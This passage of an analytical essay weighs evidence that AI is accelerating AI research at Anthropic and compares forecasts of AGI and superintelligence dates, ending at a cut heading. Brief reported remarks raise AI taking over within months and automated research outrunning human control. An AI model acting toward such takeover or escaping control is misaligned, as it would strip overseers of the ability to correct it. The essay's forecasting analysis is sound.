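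The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. This matters because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous one. METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. It did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

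METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the removals mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

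METR disclosed two possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

### About twice as fast, with a wide margin

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This type of index uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks, including when a new model is tested on benchmarks too hard for older ones.

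From October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. That uncertainty can be large. On Epoch AI's public index, for example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. The best public score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so that range covers more than seven months of progress.

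The result also depends on how far apart the index places the hardest tasks, because wider spacing makes solving a few more of them count as a bigger advance. METR got speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

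Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. This judgement rests partly on evidence that Anthropic removed, so the public data alone justify less confidence in it than METR has.

Anthropic had given the public a lower figure in August, when it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models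 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

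In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, as of October, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

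Anthropic also estimates that AI led 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people supervised Claude even when it led. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow: the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. METR did not get to complete its check of the third.

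The 26% is hard to interpret. Claude might rate work by other copies of Claude too generously, though that alone would not explain a rise from under 1% if the raters and their instructions stayed the same. More importantly, Claude could lead a quarter of the work without producing a quarter of the progress, if it led hundreds of small jobs while people made the few decisions that mattered most for the next model. That would fit METR's finding that AI cannot yet make major contributions alone.

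Two data points are also a poor basis for a forecast. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow, would reach 50% in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The last few tasks could take much longer than a smooth curve suggests if they require the most judgement.

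### From doubled progress to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves far more:

1. **Overall progress is twice as fast.** This is METR's central estimate.
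2. **Software progress is two to three times as fast.** AI capability depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Computing power has not grown any faster than before, so software must account for the whole speed-up.
3. **Research labour is four to nine times as productive.** Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own work. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in software.
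4. **The figure today is perhaps ten.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.

To illustrate the second step, suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, threefold from computing power and threefold from software. At twice the pace, it grows 81-fold a year. If computing power still contributes a factor of three, software has to contribute a factor of 27. That is three threefold gains a year instead of one, so software progress is three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

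The table starts from this example and changes one assumption at a time. The last column is the increase in labour needed when the speed-up begins, before the fourth step.

| Assumption changed | Speed of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 9× |
| Software used to supply two-thirds of progress, not half | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| AI caused only 80% of the speed-up | 2.6× | 6.8× |
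| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| Overall progress is three times as fast | 5× | 25× |
| Labour has a weight of 70% in research, not 50% | 3× | 4.8× |
| Labour has a weight of 30% | 3× | 39× |

The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour, which nobody has measured well. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could double research effort, so AI could not have tripled the speed of software progress by adding labour alone. Either experiments are a weaker bottleneck than that, or something else caused much of the speed-up.

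The fourth step is just as uncertain. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, the returns to research, *r*, are 1.2, and software has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. The labour needed would have risen from about six times to about 25 times the normal amount. If *r* were 2.5, it would have risen only to about 12 times. Cotra's figure of ten is therefore more plausible if *r* is high, or if the speed-up was smaller or built up gradually. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and accepts that the true one could be substantially higher or lower.

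Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doing everything faster, including thinking and talking. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team has to divide the work and hold meetings, so it gets less than ten times as much done.

Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic's staff, who said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But staff voted by emoji on Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and had found in previous research that people answer such questions inaccurately.

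Programming records also suggest a speed-up, but a smaller one. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Anthropic also reported that its Mythos model had made staff four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that the gain was equivalent to everyone working four times as fast. A tenfold gain would therefore be a very large change within a few months.

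### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, because better models further speed up researchers, who then build better models. A naive extrapolation, in Cotra's words, leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple calculation shows how the date could be so soon. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. If each further two years' worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next two years' worth would take six months, the two after that three months, and the two after that six weeks. However many of these steps followed, they would all fit within one year.

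The answer changes if each step adds less speed than the one before. Suppose the pace, now twice the old one, rises to 3 times, then 3.5, then 3.75, and never goes above 4. The next year would then bring a little over three years of progress, which is fast but not an explosion. One year of data from one company can't distinguish between these two patterns.

Even if acceleration continues, nobody knows how many years of progress at the old pace separate current models from ASI. AECI measures performance on tasks with gradable answers. A high enough score might show that AI could outperform a research field on well-specified problems, but not that it could choose the right problems or deal with a field where results take years.

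METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it was not confident, and Anthropic removed its analysis of several possible ones. The AI commentator Mowshowitz takes the absence of clear bottlenecks as a reason to think AI could fully take over its own development in less than a year. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, writing that AI's ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

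### Davidson's distinction between timelines and an explosion

Tom Davidson, who helped to develop the growth model, thinks people have drawn two conclusions from METR's assessment without separating them. The first is that AI will automate AI research sooner, and the second is that progress will keep accelerating once it has. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revises his view strongly on the first and only moderately on the second.

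The case for shorter timelines is that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research more than Davidson expected and is also improving faster, so full automation is closer.

An explosion depends on a loop with three links, and METR's results tell us more about some of them than others:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** Labour seems to have increased a great deal during a period with only two years' worth of progress on the index. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed.
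- **More labour produces more total research effort.** Progress sped up although training compute did not grow faster. This counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will eventually limit progress to several times the current pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.
- **More research effort produces better models.** If non-AI factors made progress easier in late 2025, the same effort now achieves more than before. Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had assumed.

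Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up still has to explain it. Unless Anthropic increased its hiring or its computing power for experiments much faster than before, research effort must have become more productive. That would make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI does supply the effort. The argument is reasonable, but a single discovery could have made progress easier for a year without making it easier in future.

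Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Even without an explosion, he expects automating AI research to make progress much faster than it is now.

### Reasoning models and the Mythos jump

Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is a good candidate for such a single discovery. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, when AI agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause of the change. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one such doubling, and Anthropic's could simply be the effect of this kind of training arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

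This would also help explain why METR found only a 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers. OpenAI's fast period began before October 2025, so a comparison that includes its models starts from a faster pace. However, METR's team saw the internal evidence and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. The material Anthropic removed includes their reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how well they answer nostalgebraist's argument.

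Another possibility is that the gain was a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that scored far above the previous trend in early 2026. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class of larger models, in which case the extra gain might not recur. Anthropic may also optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would make their scores better there than in Epoch AI's independent tests. Ramez Naam tried to put Mythos Preview's score on a public scale before he wrote the sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026).

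The newer internal models make it hard to believe that there was only a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with different trend lines and finds that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On this reading, AI did speed up research, but by less than METR's headline figure for much of 2026. The post suggests that the pace has only recently reached twice the old one. It also mentions that the share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again, which would remove one source of recent gains.

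### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

If AI tools alone could double the pace of research, other companies that use them heavily should see a similar speed-up. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and greater organisational investment.

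That is the strongest public evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its progress. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because the companies use different indexes and may use AI in different ways. Google DeepMind may also have been improving quickly before October 2025, which would reduce the contrast.

Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both could be true. AI might have become important to the company's research without speeding up progress, if easy improvements were running out at the same time.

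The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated in November that ideas are getting harder to find. This does not rule out an explosion, because the growth model already allows for it through *r*. But it means Anthropic needs more and more research just to keep its current pace, which is Cotra's fourth step.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November that AI research resembles mathematics. If the comparison holds, AI could become much better at this research very quickly, as it did at mathematics. AI could not multiply reliably in 2023, and in 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The two fields are similar in that researchers work mainly with text and symbols, and a computer can score many of the results.

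Research ideas are harder to score than proofs, though. Lean can check a proof with little computation and near certainty. A promising change to a training method may need a large, expensive experiment, because an improvement in a small model can disappear in a big one. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works. A computer could check 1,000 short proofs in an afternoon, but a company that can run ten large experiments a month would need more than eight years to test 1,000 ideas at full size.

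A valid proof also settles its question, while a higher benchmark score may only mean that a model has learned to exploit the benchmark. Alpöge and Claude had an exact statement of what they were trying to prove, but nobody has specified exactly what an AGI must be able to do. The comparison is best for the parts of AI research that have a clear target, such as making chip code run faster, and weakest for deciding which ability a model lacks and how to train that ability. If those decisions take up most of the remaining human work, progress in mathematics is little help in predicting when AI will take over that work.

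### Measurements that would separate these views

The simplest test is whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising. Its models have been gaining about 29 points a year on AECI. If the speed-up came from a delayed switch to reasoning models, that rate should stay roughly steady until October 2027, or fall. If AI's contribution is compounding, the rate should rise again. Epoch AI has compared how well straight lines, lines with a single break and several kinds of accelerating curve fit data about AI progress, and the same comparison would work here with another year of scores.

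That requires benchmarks that the best models are not yet close to mastering, and scores on Anthropic's are increasingly close to the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Messier tasks, which neither a program nor a model can easily grade, would be especially useful because METR's finding doesn't cover them.

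Anthropic could also publish the removed estimates of algorithmic progress once competitors had less to gain from them. These would test Cotra's second step directly. If the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling only slightly faster than in 2024, software could not be improving two to three times as fast.

A company could measure what AI contributes by giving its newest model to a random subset of comparable research projects. But people may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) found that more and more developers declined to join a trial of AI's effect on their speed for this reason. Those who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Comparing the newest model with the previous one, rather than with no AI, would reduce this problem.

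The same company could vary the computing power for experiments separately from the number of AI researchers. If ten times as many AI researchers found hardly any more improvements with the same computing power, computing power would already be a serious bottleneck, and Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power matter equally would overstate the importance of labour.

An assessment like METR's at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, using one shared index, would show whether the doubling is limited to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A shared index matters because combined figures can mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of the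 rise in the growth rate occurred because Anthropic, already growing about tenfold a year, came to make up a larger share of the total.

Discoveries outside the companies would be a check that doesn't depend on the companies' data. In August, in work for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. New algorithms are the most relevant of these to AI research. If researchers began to publish large improvements in training efficiency much more often, without more people or computing power, that would support Cotra's account.

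## Expert surveys and forecasts: why the dates differ

In spring 2026, the typical expert on a large forecasting panel expected AGI around 2050. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the forecasters behind a well-known scenario expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. New evidence explains part of this difference, but the two groups were also predicting different things, and people disagree about how many discoveries are still needed.

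### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents answered a similar question about occupations, and their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

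An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the 2047 date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The questions about occupations asked people to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last that machines could do, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only the 2047 date leaves out most of this uncertainty.

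The survey also described an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct. So a researcher who expects human-level AI in the 2040s may still expect very fast progress after that.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". This is good evidence that most researchers expected AGI to require something new, but little evidence about when they expected it. Someone who thought AGI needed only one addition to current approaches could have given the same answer and still expected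 AGI by 2030.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

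Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expect it in 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Combining it with the median 80% chance that AGI does arrive by then gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The forecast is also for when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after the first one does.

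In an earlier LEAP forecast, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose the word "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two differ because experts could be certain what 2030 would look like and still answer 23%, if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report.

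LEAP's members also disagree widely with one another. In 2025 they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a typical answer of about 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following year.

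### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but many readers took it as the date by which the group thought AGI was more likely than not. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

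The group has since published regular revisions, mostly about when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was late 2029. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that other people had also been moving their forecasts later as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

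After that the dates moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028, partly because of faster growth in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and now thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, not three. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland was uncertain enough to leave a 10% chance of a date after October 2070.

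Less than three months later, METR's assessment changed all three forecasts. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a more advanced system, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", would probably arrive in 2027. A company would do better with these AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

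They changed their minds because METR's figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November, which is a good reason to revise the model. However, the group had been encouraged in August when three methods gave similar dates. In November they again used several methods, and most pointed to 2027. Some of these depend on the same METR estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

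### Who changed their minds in late 2026

Other people revised their views at about the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, a large change from 2025, when he argued that the lack of continual learning would delay AGI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress soon and thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

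Demis Hassabis also shortened his forecast, from about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade in January to expecting it in two to three years by autumn. Dario Amodei, quoted by Lockwood, said in 2026 that he expected AI capable of most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years", though companies might take another one to five years to put it to use. According to Live Science, Ray Kurzweil has not changed his forecast since 2005 and expects AGI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045.

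Forecasts can also move later. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but by August found that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Forecasts that reverse direction twice in 18 months depend heavily on recent news. That may be reasonable when the news is informative, but the late 2026 dates could change again if the next assessment is disappointing.

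### From missing breakthroughs to dates

Most people who expect AGI to need new ideas don't say how they turn that belief into a date. A simple model shows how it can be done. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that none arrives in *t* years is e^(−λt), and the chance of exactly one is λt × e^(−λt). If AGI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, the chance of having both within *t* years is what remains:

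P = 1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt)

A rate of 0.1 breakthroughs a year, or one per decade on average, gives a 9% chance of AGI within five years. A rate of 0.3 gives a 44% chance. If AGI needs only one breakthrough, the chance at the higher rate is 78%.

| Breakthroughs needed, in sequence | Chance within 5 years at 0.1 a year | Chance within 5 years at 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 44% |
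| 3 | 1% | 19% |

Two people can agree that AGI is possible, and on everything today's models can do, and still disagree sharply about whether it will arrive by 2031.

The model assumes that the rate is constant and that finding one breakthrough doesn't make the next easier. It also assumes that work on the second can't begin until somebody has found the first. If researchers could look for both at once, the 44% would rise to 60%. The model covers only the discovery of ideas, and developers would still need time to build a system that uses them.

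The number of breakthroughs needed matters at least as much as the rate. In April, Hassabis put the chance that gradual improvement would be enough at about 50%. Suppose someone with that view gives a 50% chance that no breakthrough is needed, 25% that one is, and 25% that two are. The chance that all the necessary ideas would exist within five years is then 80% at the higher rate and 62% at the lower one. For someone certain that two are needed, the chances are 44% and 9%.

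Nobody can directly measure how often researchers find ideas they haven't yet identified, so the obvious substitute is the rate of past breakthroughs. Someone might count four since 2012 (the network that learned to label ImageNet photographs, the transformer, large-scale pretraining and reasoning models), or about 0.29 a year. Counting only the transformer gives 0.07. Even if everyone agreed on four, a count that small would be consistent with any rate between about 0.08 and 0.73 a year, which puts the chance of two more within five years anywhere from 6% to 88%. The missing ideas may also be harder than the ones already found.

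The rate of breakthroughs may not stay constant either. If AI doubled it from 0.1 to 0.2 per year, the chance of at least two breakthroughs within five years would rise from 9% to 26%. But if the abstraction barrier exists, more AI researchers might hardly raise the rate for the ideas that matter most.

### Rutherford and Szilard on nuclear energy

Past experts have made similar judgements about missing ideas. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases more neutrons to hit others.

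Nuclear power needed at least two discoveries, which is easy to miss because people often tell this story to show how quickly an expert can be proved wrong. Szilard thought of the chain reaction almost immediately, but he didn't know which element would sustain it. The second discovery took five years, until chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

Experts could also be wrong about the engineering. Niels Bohr thought that separating enough uranium for a bomb would mean turning a whole country into a factory, according to an essay in Imagining the Digital Future. The American project did employ about 130,000 people, but it produced a bomb within a few years.

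Nuclear fusion is a reason not to rely on this example. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. The basic physics was already known, but more than 70 years later there is still no fusion power station.

### McCarthy and Russell on what AI lacked

In 1955 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and three colleagues proposed that a carefully chosen group could in one summer make significant progress on problems such as language and forming concepts. But by 2007 he was writing that most AI researchers thought human-level AI needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

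The later view was more sensible, but it turned out to be only partly right. The transformer was a new idea, but neural networks and the main method of training them were decades old. Much of what had been missing was computing power and data. The progress came from neural networks, whereas McCarthy had worked mainly on giving computers knowledge in the form of logic.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell named four areas where AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and estimated that superhuman AI was about 80 years away.

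| Missing ability in 2019 | Example of what it involves | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Reading a book and using what it says | Largely achieved |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Building on centuries of physics to detect gravitational waves | Partial |
| Discovering actions | Inventing useful larger steps, so that long plans become manageable | Partial |
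| Managing mental activity | Deciding which line of thought is worth pursuing | Largely achieved where answers can be checked |

Models can now read and use almost any text and answer most everyday questions. The architecture that made this possible was two years old when Russell's book came out. A breakthrough he was waiting for may already have happened by then, though its importance was not yet clear.

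Cumulative learning is harder to judge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would build on a huge body of earlier mathematics, but models learn most of that in training and don't yet reliably build on their own work.

Agents can now organise days of work in software and mathematics. Many of the larger steps they use, such as "write a test first", come from human text, so it is unclear how many they can discover on their own.

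Reasoning models have made the most direct progress on managing mental activity, since they can drop an approach that isn't working. Choosing a research question for the coming year requires a similar skill applied over a much longer period, and they still seem to depend on people for that.

This record supports people who expect current methods to go further than experts think. Two of Russell's four gaps have largely closed in seven years, mainly through pretraining and reinforcement learning. But the other two overlap with continual learning and forming new concepts, which researchers still name as missing. One expert's list is also a small sample, and a different reader could mark every item "partial".

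### Different definitions

Many disagreements about dates are partly disagreements about what is supposed to happen:

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work | 2050, if before 2100 |
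| Hassabis, autumn 2026 | AI matches human cognition across a broad range | 2028–2029 |
| Authors of AI 2027, November 2026 | AI can replace all human researchers at an AI company | 2027 |

The last milestone requires AI to excel only at AI research, while the LEAP definition also covers the work of nursing managers, judges and architects. A person could believe both forecasts if they expected AI to automate AI research in 2027 and then take many years to master everything else. Most people who expect automation that early don't expect such a long delay, because they think automated researchers would quickly build more general systems. They therefore disagree with the LEAP panel partly about how much automated research would speed up progress in other fields.

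None of these milestones matches the definition of AGI as AI about as capable as a typical person. Most are stricter, so AGI in that sense could arrive well before the dates in the table. Live Science gives the 2047 date as a forecast for superintelligence, but the date is for AI that beats individual workers at every task, which is a lower bar than beating a whole research field.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the *State of AI Report 2026* with a prediction for the next 12 months that reads "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and that he judged two of last year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. It is hard to see how he could grade this one without a definition of AGI.

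### Trust in trends

Forecasters also differ in how far they expect a trend to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that the length of software tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months. It argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can master these benchmarks without becoming AGI, progress will slow markedly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. The essay's best guess was a slowdown, but METR's figures in November still showed a doubling every three to four months.

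Going from tasks that take eight hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about eight doublings. That would take two years and four months if each doubling takes 3.5 months, or four years and eight months at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

The simple model that Lifland and colleagues used in August is sensitive in the same way. It takes the speed-up that AI gives programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result keeps doubling until programmers are 20 times as fast, which is their estimate for an Automated Coder. Small changes to the starting figures shift the answer by more than a year:

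| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2× | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo's own estimates are in the second row. The 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a trial of AI's effect on programmers, and METR thinks this result is too low.

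### Real-world friction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on how slowly the world changes. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, each of which happens at its own pace. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners had redesigned the building and the way people worked in it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence.

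This is a strong argument about jobs and economic growth, but a weaker one about whether ASI can exist. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that already works. AI companies face much less friction when they use AI for their own research, since they can install a new model the day it is ready. Friction would still matter to an intelligence explosion if AI needed experience from the outside world to improve, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect for many skills, because organizations such as hospitals could keep it from getting that experience.

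They also doubt that AI could do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at predicting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, no amount of intelligence would make ASI, as defined here, possible in those areas. DeepMind's hurricane forecasts beat a team of experts with excellent tools, but storms follow physical laws and are well recorded, while elections have far fewer precedents. The claim remains plausible for some tasks, and forecasting contests could test it.

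### Incentives on every side

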